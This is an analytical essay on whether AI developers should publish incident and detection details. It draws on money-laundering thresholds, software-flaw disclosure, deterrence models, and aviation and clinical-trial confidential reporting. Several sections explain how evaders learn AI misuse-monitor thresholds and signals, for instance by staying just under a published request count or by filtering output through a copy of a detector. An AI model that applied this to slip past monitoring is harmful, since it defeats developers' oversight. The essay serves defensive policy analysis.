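US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. The Treasury set that figure in 1972 and has not adjusted it for inflation, according to the US Government Accountability Office. It still applied in September 2026, when PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reported that the Treasury was considering an increase. By the mid-1980s, as Jensen and colleagues recount, criminals were splitting large sums into deposits below the reporting threshold, and in 1986 Congress made the practice a crime. The standard example in FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)*, guidance from the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, is a customer who deposits $9,900 on several days.

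Splitting cash into smaller deposits takes time and often several helpers, so knowing the exact limit is valuable. Someone with $99,000 in cash who knows the limit can make ten deposits of $9,900. If they knew only that a limit existed, and feared it might be as low as $3,000, they would need at least 34 deposits.

Banks have also adapted by reporting deposits that look split and generally setting confidential alert thresholds below $10,000, so a launderer who stays just under the public figure may still trigger an alert. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), a conference paper, describes a statistically significant rise in reported splitting in spring 2020, when the pandemic closed many cash-heavy businesses. It suggests that launderers had been mixing their money with those businesses' takings and turned to splitting when they no longer could, which drew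 the banks' attention. If so, many launderers had avoided splitting while they had a better method. More generally, the US Department of Justice (2018) told Congress that criminals look for weaknesses in a bank's compliance.

None of this shows how much difference publication makes, because every US bank has the same public limit, which leaves nothing to compare it with. *How strong are international standards in practice* (Nershi, 2025) makes a comparison using cryptocurrency trades. In 2019 the international body that sets standards against money laundering told exchanges to check the identity of customers who trade 1,000 dollars or euros or more. Some countries adopted that threshold, others required checks on all customers, and others had no rules yet. Nershi recorded 150 million trades over two months in 2020, fitted a smooth curve to the number of trades of each size, and looked for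 a surplus of trades just below 1,000.

In five of the six groups of trades that Nershi tested, exchanges with the threshold had a surplus just below it. Exchanges that checked everyone had no surplus, and neither did exchanges with no duty to check anyone. A preference for round numbers doesn't explain the pattern, because the exchanges with the threshold generally had no surplus below 500 or 1,500. When the British Virgin Islands introduced the rule during the study, the share of trades just below the threshold rose there but not at unregulated exchanges.

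Nershi describes the surplus as two to three times the expected number of trades in most groups, and eight times in trades of bitcoin for yen. But the formula in the paper divides the surplus across the whole range below the threshold by the average for one tenth of that range. Under that formula, the estimates mean a surplus of roughly 20–30% in most groups and 80% for yen, which is still a clear response. We can't tell from the data how many of these customers were criminals, and some may just have disliked handing over identity documents.

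Jensen and colleagues applied a similar method to thresholds that were supposed to be secret. They checked about 300,000 of Spar Nord's transactions from 2019 for an unusually high number just below each threshold and an unusually low number just above it. They found no sign of splitting. One threshold was later abolished, and transaction sizes in the month before the change did not differ significantly from those in the same period a year later.

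This is good news for the bank, but the test could have missed a few well-informed launderers. In simulations, it reliably found splitting when launderers split 0.5% of transactions. When they split 0.1%, it missed every case in the smaller dataset, or 49 of 50,000 transactions. Comparing the Danish bank with the cryptocurrency exchanges is also risky because the customers and penalties differ. The comparison among exchanges is stronger evidence that people respond to a public threshold, and the Danish result is at least consistent with secrecy working.

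### When a software flaw is public

Publishing a bank's detection threshold helps people who want to stay below it but doesn't help the bank. Publishing a software flaw helps attackers, but defenders can also act on the information.

Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detectors at 960 firms to compare flaws announced to everyone at once with flaws first reported only to the people who could fix them. Attacks on the first group began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms. They also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same. An earlier version of the study, Ransbotham and Mitra's *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), found that the total was slightly lower for the first group.

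In a post for LSE Business Review, the researchers explain that attackers give up on a flaw when it stops working, so the earlier end to attacks suggests that full disclosure also made defenders act faster. They don't conclude that either policy is better. The effect on attackers was stronger when many flaws came out at once, possibly because attackers prefer to strike when security staff are overloaded. Even if the number of attacks is the same, those that arrive before a firm has prepared may do more harm.

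Attackers now exploit flaws sooner than they used to. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports Google's estimates of how long after a patch's release attackers first exploit the flaw. The average was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that, on average, attackers exploited the flaw before the patch came out. A few flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months could lower the average considerably.

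VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the firm newly listed 495 flaws as exploited in the first half of 2026. Of these, 116 (23%) came under attack on or before the day they entered the standard public catalogue, down from 29% in 2025. About 30% had been in the catalogue for more than a year before the first known attack. The share that attackers found without any publication may be lower than 23%, because some flaws appear in public advisories before they reach the catalogue, as a VulnCheck researcher says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026).

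For the rest, the median time between a flaw's publication and its entry on VulnCheck's list fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. These figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* puts that share at 0.8% of the flaws disclosed in 2025, so publication usually leads to no known attack.

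Public threat reports, such as the one that prompted Bianco's pyramid, resemble AI incident reports more closely because they reveal how defenders recognise a group. Their effect is harder to isolate. Kutscher's observation that attackers change infrastructure rapidly doesn't show that reports cause the changes, since a group that gets new addresses every week will do so whether or not anyone publishes the old ones. A researcher would have to compare the group's habits before and after the report with those of similar groups that no report had named. Bianco's complaint does show that publication can leave defenders worse off even when the data is good. Mandiant's appendices revealed to the hacking group what Mandiant knew, while most defenders ignored the parts that would have hurt the group most.

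### How much of this applies to AI incidents

The evidence on thresholds applies most directly. If a developer reviews any account that makes ten suspicious requests in a day, and that number becomes public, some customers will probably stop at nine. Like the traders who stayed just below 1,000 dollars, they know what the rule counts and can adjust it with almost no effort. Many AI monitors work differently. For example, a model might give each conversation a risk score and alert staff when the score is above 0.8. Knowing that threshold helps users much less, because they can't see their own scores, but it would help a great deal if they could run the same monitor themselves.

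The software findings are harder to apply to AI incidents. Full disclosure had a benefit in Mitra and Ransbotham's data because it pushed hundreds of firms to protect themselves. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and one company can warn the others privately about the thirty accounts. Publishing the same indicators would give the public little protection. The case for warning privately is weaker when many parties need to act, such as all the businesses whose websites a faulty purchasing agent might visit.

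These studies also don't measure how much an AI developer's detection rate would fall after a given release, which is what the developer most needs to know. That depends partly on what evaders can learn without the release. Suppose a developer judges each account separately and catches half of those that misuse the model. A group that tries thirty accounts can estimate the detection rate to within about 18 percentage points. A person acting alone who makes three attempts has a one-in-eight chance of seeing no response at all, and may wrongly conclude that nobody is watching. The lone person would therefore learn more than the group from a published overall rate. But if staff close all thirty accounts together, the group learns little more than it would from one account.

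Trial and error reveals much less about the signal that triggered an alert than about the overall detection rate. When its account is closed, a group learns that something gave it away, but not what, and if it changes several habits at once, it can't tell which change mattered. If staff close accounts some days after the alert, the group also can't be sure which action caused the closure. So withholding the overall detection rate probably does little to stop a well-resourced group, while withholding the signal and the exact delay protects information the group would struggle to get.

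A developer could test on its own systems whether releasing incident details helps people evade detection. Where a monitor uses a simple count, staff can check for an unusually large number of accounts just below the threshold, as Jensen and colleagues did, and compare the months before and after a release. That would also help them notice a leak by an insider. The method needs a lot of data, so a developer with a few hundred cases of misuse would probably find nothing even if some users had adapted. It could instead ask one team of testers to stage misuse before the release and a second team to stage the same kinds afterward, with the second team allowed to read everything the developer had published.

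## When does sharing help defenders more than evaders?

A release that helps evaders may still be worth making if it helps defenders more. Two principles of security give opposite advice here. The first comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of everything except the key. Armies lose equipment and spies steal plans, but changing a key is quick. Internet encryption follows the same principle. Anyone can read how the widely used RSA method works, and people trust it largely because experts have attacked it for decades without breaking it.

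The other principle is that a defence that relies on surprise fails once someone describes it, which is why armies don't publish maps of their minefields. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, defends this kind of secrecy in software, arguing that an undiscovered flaw often poses little danger to the public until someone publishes it.

A monitor that met Kerckhoffs's standard would catch the thirty accounts even if the group had read its code. Few monitors can do that, because they have to detect misuse by its outward signs, and people who know the signs can change them. Random checks come closest to meeting the standard. If reviewers read one in five conversations, picked at random, the group can know the rule without knowing which conversations the reviewers will read.

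### What attackers can find out for themselves

Peter Swire, a law professor, tried to reconcile the two principles in a 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. He asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The answers give four cases, shown here with examples from AI monitoring that are not Swire's.

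| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain: the fact that one person can open several accounts | Open source: a fault in common agent software that attackers already exploit |
| Much help to attackers | Military: the number of requests that triggers a review | Information sharing: the network addresses behind the thirty accounts |

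The network addresses are the hard case, because both sides could use them.

How much a disclosure helps attackers depends on what they could learn without it. Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), names three factors: how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they can tell each other. A pit covered with leaves may stop the first trespasser, but if he warns his friends, they will walk around it. Traps in software are even easier to get around. Suppose a program has twelve ways in, eleven of which trigger a trap that permanently freezes it. An attacker with only one copy would be foolish to try, but one with a dozen copies can test every path and then post the safe one online.

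Swire therefore advises defenders facing repeated, low-effort attacks to assume that attackers will learn the design, and to build a defense that works anyway. If they can't, they can keep changing the defense so that what attackers learned earlier is out of date.

A developer should expect users to work out its filters, because a user sees a refusal at once and can reword the prompt and try again. If staff instead close an account days later, the user learns much less about what the staff saw. Secrecy can therefore protect a silent monitor for a long time, even from users who make many attempts, but an incident report that describes the monitor would end that protection.

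Some of Swire's readers thought he overrated secrecy. On a security mailing list, Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, objected that attackers can run any program as often as they need to. Swire replied that they can't always do so when the program runs on someone else's system. Both points apply to AI. Anyone who has downloaded a model can test it as often as they like without being watched, but a developer that hosts its own model can close the accounts of people who probe it.

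Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that defenders have to estimate how much attackers learn from each attack, and will make bad decisions if they guess too low. Defenders also can't see how well attackers share information with each other. Swire agreed that the estimate is often difficult. He added that there is less reason to withhold information if attackers need only a rough idea to get started and can work out the rest by trial and error.

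*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a related conclusion from a formal model of software vendors, users and a hacker. In the model, disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only when the hacker could find an unknown flaw with little effort anyway.

### Announcing where the monitors are

Monitors can deter misuse as well as catch it, and sometimes they deter more people when everyone knows where they are. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2004) shows this with police on a road. When there are too few police to worry drivers if they hid, they should announce where they are, because drivers will at least slow down there. With plenty of police, hiding is better because drivers will slow down everywhere.

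The same argument works for AI monitoring. Suppose monitors cover a share q of all activity and catch every misuse there. An evader gains g from an attempt and pays a penalty F if caught. If evaders know q but not which places the monitors cover, they abstain when

q × F ≥ g, or equivalently g/F ≤ q

If the developer announces the places, evaders abstain there as long as g is less than F, and go ahead everywhere else. With q at 0.2, the results are:

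| Gain divided by penalty (g/F) | Attempts deterred if the places are secret | Attempts deterred if the places are public |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All | One fifth |
| 0.3 | None | One fifth |

Real evaders don't all have the same ratio. If some have a ratio of 0.1 and the others 0.3, secrecy deters only the first group, so it works better than announcement when that group makes up more than a fifth of all evaders.

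The developer can also announce part of the truth. Lazear's example is the Fourth of July weekend of 2004, when the California Highway Patrol said on television that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80. Drivers knew the patrols would be on that road, but not exactly where. In the second row of the table, the developer could announce that it was concentrating its monitors on two-thirds of the activity, and check conversations there at random. The chance of getting caught there would rise from 0.2 to 0.3, just enough to deter everyone in that part. This would deter two-thirds of attempts, compared with one-fifth under full announcement and none under secrecy.

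The concentration can also shift over time. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) found in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that random bursts of heavy surveillance can be part of the best police strategy for minimising crime.

But a developer may want to catch people as well as deter them. Lazear points out that a tax authority with few auditors deters more fraud by announcing what it will audit, but collects more money by keeping quiet and fining the cheats it finds. In the second row, a developer that kept quiet would deter nobody, but it would catch a fifth of the attempts and could learn from them how people misuse its model.

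Two of Lazear's assumptions fit organised misuse badly. He treats each mile of road separately, so a driver who slows down for the police doesn't speed more elsewhere to make up for it. The thirty-account group wants to complete one break-in and would move it to a place without monitors. Lazear also assumes that the penalty is larger than the gain from speeding. If a group loses only an account that it can replace for a few dollars, neither hiding nor announcing coverage will deter it. The argument for announcing coverage therefore fits casual abusers better, since they may have only one account and not want to lose it. It doesn't apply to the purchasing agent unless the agent responds to penalties as people do.

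### A worked example of restricted sharing

If deterrence fails, developers have to catch the attempts, and sharing can help them do it. In this invented example, evaders make 100 attempts on one developer's systems and 100 on its peers' systems. The developer catches 80 and the peers catch 20. If the developer shared its detection method with the peers in confidence, they would catch 70. If it published the method instead, the peers would benefit at first, but evaders would adapt, and the developer and its peers would each end up catching 50.

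| | Developer misses | Peers miss | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Restricted sharing | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Publication, after evaders adapt | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Restricted sharing halves the number of missed attempts. Publication doesn't change the total, but the developer that did the work misses 30 more attempts while its peers miss 30 fewer, so no developer would willingly publish under these conditions.

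The developer doesn't gain directly from restricted sharing either, since it misses 20 attempts in both cases. It may gain indirectly if attackers start to avoid it. eWeek's *How Sharing Thwarts Hacks* reports that two researchers, Schechter and Smith, argue that people who attack common software will stay away from organisations known to share data about attacks. An attacker who has spent time and money on a method doesn't want the first victim to warn the others. The same could be true of AI misuse, provided evaders know that the developer shares. A sharing group therefore has a reason to publicise its membership even if it keeps the shared data secret.

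Publication does better than restricted sharing under other assumptions. Each row below changes the example in a different way.

| Changed assumption | Missed with restricted sharing | Missed with publication |
|---|---|---|
| Evaders can barely adapt. The developer still catches 80 after publication, and the peers catch 75 because outside researchers improve the method | 50 | 45 |
| Evaders also make 200 attempts on defenders outside the sharing group, who catch 20% without the method and 50% after publication | 210 | 200 |
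| Evaders make 100 attempts on such outsiders, and there is a 50% chance that the shared method leaks to evaders | 155 | 150 |
| The attempts continue for three months. Publication pushes everyone to make repairs, so they miss only 20 a month after the first month | 150 | 140 |

In the third row, a leak cuts what the developer and its peers catch to 50 each, while the outsiders still catch only 20 because nobody has told them anything. A larger sharing group would include more of these outsiders but would probably also be more likely to leak. Swire described this problem in mass-market software. If Microsoft tried to describe a flaw in its e-mail program only to authorised technicians, it would have to tell thousands of people or more, and hackers would soon hear of it.

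The results in all four rows are close enough that small changes to the numbers would reverse them. The example mainly shows what a developer needs to estimate before choosing: how quickly evaders can adapt, how many defenders restricted sharing would leave out, how likely a leak is, and whether publication would lead anyone to fix the cause. For the thirty accounts, restricted sharing looks better, since a new network address costs the group almost nothing and a few developers could use the information. If purchasing agents from many companies all had the same fault, publication would look better, because thousands of shops might need to protect themselves and an agent that wasn't trying to hide would have no reason to adapt.

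### Deadlines for repairs

The last row of the table depends on publication making people repair things faster. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this for software. In its model, a public body learns of a flaw, gives the vendor a protected period to release a patch, and then tells everyone. The vendor decides how fast to work, and typically takes longer than would be best for society.

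Suppose, for example, that a flaw costs a vendor $10,000 a week and its customers $90,000 a week. Extra engineers could fix it four weeks sooner for $100,000. That would save the vendor only $40,000, so it wouldn't hire them, even though the vendor and its customers together would save $400,000. The vendor has more reason to hurry if it knows that the flaw will become public on a fixed date and that attacks and complaints will follow.

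In the model, the public body should therefore make the protected period shorter than the vendor would like. The vendor then sometimes releases the patch on the day of disclosure. More time doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, the public body can set an even shorter deadline, because those users benefit from the news immediately. But their ability to protect themselves can also raise the total cost to society, because users who do so impose costs on those who can't.

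Publication deadlines are useful for AI incidents when the developer can repair the cause. In the pump case, engineers could remove the agent's access to saved cards, and a deadline would give their managers a reason to prioritize this. A deadline makes less sense for the signal that exposed the thirty accounts. There is nothing to patch, so a deadline would only set the date when the group learns what to change. The developer could use the time to look for a second signal but might not find one. It therefore seems better to set deadlines for describing causes and decide separately about detection details.

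### When there is no patch

AI researchers took many of their ideas about disclosure from software security. In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would release its text-generating model GPT-2 in stages because people might use it to write fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two critics, both master's students at Brown University, built and published their own version to show that anyone could copy the model. One of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common for software flaws.

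*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that the comparison with software flaws is misleading. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the vendor can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and millions of computers can install it automatically. Other weaknesses are much harder to remove. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing was normal.

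Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to be more like the locks, because it often exploits how people deal with each other. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no company can patch. A program that detects artificial speech might require monitoring everyone's calls and would sometimes flag real people.

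People can turn knowledge about detection into knowledge about evasion. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, built a detector for its output. When the team used the detector to filter the articles, the articles that got through were harder to detect unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. An evader with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering.

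According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to have discovered its contents themselves. Publishing can therefore help some attackers even if the most serious ones already know the information. A state agency may not need an incident report to learn how developers link accounts, and a novice may not read it, but many people have skills between those two levels.

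Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were writing about research papers and models, not incident reports. Their conclusion also applies less well to models that developers host and can repair centrally than it does to downloaded models or to scams that work because the victim trusts a voice.

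### Who checks what stays secret?

One objection to all of these arguments for secrecy is that a developer can use it to hide poor work. Swire expects companies with monopoly power, and government agencies that face no competition, to keep more secret than is good for society. An AI developer may have many competitors, but only its own staff know how much its monitors miss, so customers can't compare developers on this. Swire also separates security from accountability. He thinks that publishing the code of Carnivore, an e-mail surveillance system used by US investigators, probably wouldn't make it more secure, but that openness might be justified for other reasons, such as checking that its users obey the law. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise leave accountability out of their calculation and say that researchers must weigh it separately.

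A developer can answer part of the objection by letting some outsiders see what it withholds from the public. For example, an auditor under a duty of confidentiality could read the raw records and test the monitors while the public saw only the conclusions. The developer can also publish a good deal without publishing everything. In Farber's *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), a mailing-list post, David Byrden complained that Swire's article treated disclosure as if it had to include every detail.

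Sharing methods with only a few auditors gives up the wide scrutiny that open publication provides. The RSA encryption system earned its reputation because anyone could attack it. A few auditors will miss things that thousands of strangers might find, and a developer that picks its own auditors may pick lenient ones. So the auditors need to be independent, and they need a test that the developer can't pass just by keeping its methods secret.

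Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if its design is known, suggests a test. Auditors could ask some testers to evade the monitors without inside knowledge and others to do so after reading the full design. If the monitors catch 80% of the first group's attempts and 50% of the second group's, then 30 percentage points of the catch rate depend on secrecy. The auditors could publish the 50%. This would give evaders some idea of their odds without revealing which habits to drop, and it would give the public a figure that should hold up reasonably well even if the design leaked. If the second figure were 5%, the monitor would depend almost entirely on secrecy, and the auditors would have good reason to tell a regulator straight away and give the developer time for repairs before telling anyone else.

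## How do aviation and medicine separate review from disclosure?

If auditors read a developer's records in confidence, someone has to decide what they may see and what they may share. Aviation and medicine have worked on this problem for decades. The table shows how four of their systems divide access.

| System | Who sees the detailed records | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), for reports by US pilots and other aviation staff | NASA's analysts | Many of the accounts, without names |
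| Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a pool of US airlines' data | Each airline sees its own; a non-profit company analyses all of them without names | Very little |
| The data monitoring committee of a clinical trial | The committee and an independent statistician | The results, after the trial ends |
| Sentinel, for the safety of medicines on sale in the US | The insurer or hospital group that holds them | Study findings and totals |

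### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

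The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It soon asked NASA to handle the reports, because NASA has no power to punish pilots. ASRS opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it works:

1. The reporter fills in a form. A strip at the top identifies the reporter, and the rest describes what happened.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they can alert whoever is able to fix it, without naming the reporter.
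3. The analysts group reports of the same event and choose some for closer study.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up anything the form left out.
5. NASA removes all identifying details and returns the strip to the reporter.
6. After a final check, the account enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

NASA needs the reporter's name only so that it can call with follow-up questions. A fully anonymous system would feel safer to reporters, but Wei and Heim note that it can make follow-up impossible. NASA keeps the name only as long as it needs it, and after that has no name to hand over. It also bars its analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, from having ongoing jobs with the FAA or the airlines.

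The returned strip is the reporter's proof that they filed a report. The FAA doesn't use ASRS reports to punish anyone, but it may learn of the same mistake from another source. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they meet the conditions in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must have had no violations in the previous five years and must have sent the report within 10 days. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer whose agent unexpectedly bought a pump, but not one that had knowingly switched off the monitor.

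Removing identities can make safety problems harder to spot. According to the FAA, the records also left out the aircraft's make and model until 1995, so a reader couldn't have noticed that one model kept having the same fault. NASA could include these details in new reports, but if it had already destroyed the originals of the old reports, nobody could add the make and model to those.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. NASA says ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. ASRS sent out 36 alerts that month. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert, but people often do. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake closed pavement for pavement in use.

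The number of reports is a poor measure of how safe flying is. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, mostly because the pandemic grounded so many flights. Dividing by the number of flights wouldn't solve the problem, since people choose whether to report. Some have never heard of ASRS, and some report mainly for the immunity. NASA doesn't verify the accounts either, and even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to work out trends but recommends them for finding hazards.

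NASA tried to measure trends separately, with a survey. According to GAO's *NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service Project Was Designed Appropriately* (2009), the researchers planned to interview a range of aviation staff to produce statistically reliable estimates of risks. A survey can do this because researchers choose whom to ask. An AI developer that reads a random sample of unflagged runs has the same advantage over one that waits for complaints.

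### Airlines that pool their data

A hazard may occur too rarely at any one airline for that airline to recognise a pattern. In 2007, the FAA and the industry launched ASIAS to look for such patterns across airlines. It combines flight-recorder data with safety reports that employees file with their airlines. An early study of an increase in false and unnecessary ground-proximity warnings in Northern California helped identify other places in the country with the same problem.

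The non-profit company MITRE holds the data. Airlines remove crew and company names before sending anything, and ASIAS says that no participant can directly access another's data. MITRE's analysts add radar tracks, weather data and other records. Every analysis needs approval from a board whose members come from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labour organisations. An airline can compare its figures with the combined figures of similar airlines. Findings go to joint government and industry safety teams, which decide whether anyone should act.

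The airlines evidently trust this arrangement. Participation is voluntary, yet MITRE says the 46 airlines that take part account for over 99% of US airline operations. But MITRE can't make them send good data. One airline told government auditors that it captured only about 60–75% of its flight data each month because it didn't have enough maintenance staff to download the rest.

Those auditors, from the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), were more worried about the people who couldn't see the results. DOT OIG's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) found that the FAA had only about 70 accounts with access to the confidential data, and that most inspectors who oversee airlines never saw any of it. Among the inspectors and analysts who answered a survey and had heard of ASIAS, 74% thought national trends would improve their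 work. The FAA had promised to provide these trends by December 2010, then moved the date to December 2015. Inspectors still didn't have them when DOT OIG (2021) looked again.

FAA official Clayton Foushee defended the secrecy as necessary to get airlines to hand over information, according to The Washington Times (2013). He also credited ASIAS with helping officials adopt 16 major safety initiatives. The auditors counted 76 safety measures from the main joint team since 2007 and attributed only five to the confidential data, though their count and Foushee's may not cover the same things.

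Foushee's argument is good for raw records, since an airline that expected fines would probably stop sending them. It is much weaker for national trends, because an inspector who learns that one type of aircraft has a recurring problem doesn't learn which airline reported it. Airlines may still dislike inspectors using those trends to ask better questions, and airlines have seats on the board. AI developers that pooled their incident data under a similar board could also withhold useful totals from their regulator, unless the agreement stated from the start which totals the regulator would get.

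### Trial results that the sponsor can't see

A clinical trial typically compares a new treatment with an existing one or a placebo. Often neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. Somebody still has to watch the results, in case the new treatment is killing people or works so well that withholding it from the other patients would be wrong. In many large trials, the sponsor, usually a drug company, appoints a data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians who have no stake in the outcome.

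A statistician from outside the sponsor's trial team prepares two reports for each meeting. The sponsor and the trial's leaders can attend the open session and discuss how many patients have joined, how much data is missing, and results for all patients combined. They leave before the closed session, where the committee and the independent statistician compare the two groups. The committee then recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, normally without revealing the figures behind its advice.

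Sponsors stay out of the closed session because people who know the interim results might change the trial. A company might switch to measuring an outcome on which its drug looks better, and doctors might stop enrolling patients if they thought they knew the answer. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial whose interim results were released. It was testing whether a weight-loss drug raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and death from heart disease. After a quarter of the planned number of these events, 35 had occurred in patients taking the drug and 59 in patients taking the placebo. The sponsor made these figures public in 2015. By the halfway point the numbers were 90 and 102, so most of the apparent benefit had gone. The trial ended early because of the release, without determining whether the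 drug raised the risk.

Early results are often misleading simply because they involve few events. Statisticians measure how surprising a difference is with a number called z. If the treatment has no effect, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time. For two groups of about the same size, a good approximation is

z ≈ difference between the counts ÷ √(total count)

This gives 24 ÷ √94, or about 2.5, for the early figures and 12 ÷ √192, or about 0.9, for the later ones. Someone who looked only at the early figures and used the ordinary limit of 1.96 would have concluded that the drug protected the heart.

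Each extra look gives chance another opportunity to produce a result like this. If a committee looks three times at evenly spaced points and uses 1.96 each time, the probability of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to about 11%. With ten looks it is about 19%. O'Brien and Fleming (1979), in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials*, proposed limits that start very high and come down as data accumulates. For three looks, the limit at look k is

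limit = 2.004 × √(3/k)

| Look | Share of the data | Limit for z | Chance of a false alarm at this look, taken alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One third | 3.47 | 0.05% |
| 2 | Two thirds | 2.45 | 1.4% |
| 3 | All | 2.00 | 4.5% |

The chance of a false alarm across all three looks is 5%. The last limit is only slightly above 1.96, so the trial loses very little by adding the two early looks. Committees treat the limits as guides and can recommend stopping for other reasons, such as an unexpected kind of injury.

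### The same rule for a rising incident count

Staff who watch an incident count every quarter also give chance repeated opportunities to alarm them. Suppose the purchasing agent's developer expects 100 confirmed incidents a quarter and will check the running total after each of three quarters. If incidents occur independently, a count varies by roughly its own square root, so

z ≈ (actual total − expected total) ÷ √(expected total)

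The table shows the totals that would raise an alarm.

| After quarter | Expected total | Alarm with a limit of 1.96 each time | Alarm with the O'Brien-Fleming limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 135 |
| 2 | 200 | 228 | 235 |
| 3 | 300 | 334 | 335 |

Under the O'Brien-Fleming limits, the alarm goes off when the total is 35 above what the developer expected, whichever quarter it is. This cuts the chance of a false alarm about a rise from roughly 5% to 2.5% over the three quarters, but real increases can take longer to detect. If the true rate rose to 125 a quarter, the alarm would probably go off in the second quarter rather than the first. The response to a single very serious incident shouldn't have to wait for the alarm.

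A rise from 100 to 160 would set off the alarm at once, but the alarm only means that chance is an unlikely explanation. Heavier use or better monitoring could still explain the rise. The developer therefore needs to write down beforehand how it will adjust the expected total for both. Otherwise, managers who didn't like an alarm could choose an adjustment that cancelled it. An outside statistician could hold the rule and do the calculation, as in a clinical trial.

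The calculation also depends on knowing the expected number fairly well. If the 100 comes from a single earlier quarter, the true average could easily be 90 or 110. And if one fault produces forty incidents in a week, the count will vary much more than the formula assumes, so it would be better to count causes instead of incidents. Publishing the rule should be fairly safe, because it doesn't reveal what leads staff to review any particular account.

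### Questions that travel to the data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives reports of bad reactions to medicines, and they have the same weakness as ASRS reports, since nobody knows how many reactions go unreported. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to develop a way of checking such reports against the records of large numbers of patients. After a pilot called Mini-Sentinel, the full Sentinel system began in 2016. The FDA could have tried to gather everyone's medical records in one place. Instead, insurers and hospital groups keep their own records, and the FDA sends them questions:

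1. Each participating organisation arranges a copy of its records in a common format.
2. The FDA chooses a question, such as how many new users of two drugs later went to hospital with bleeding.
3. A coordinating centre writes one program to answer it and sends the program to the participants.
4. Each participant runs the program on its own computers and checks the output.
5. The participants return summaries, mostly counts, which the centre combines for the FDA.

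The FDA publishes findings from these studies. If the counts leave doubt about what happened to patients, participants can retrieve a few medical charts and remove identifying details before reviewers read them.

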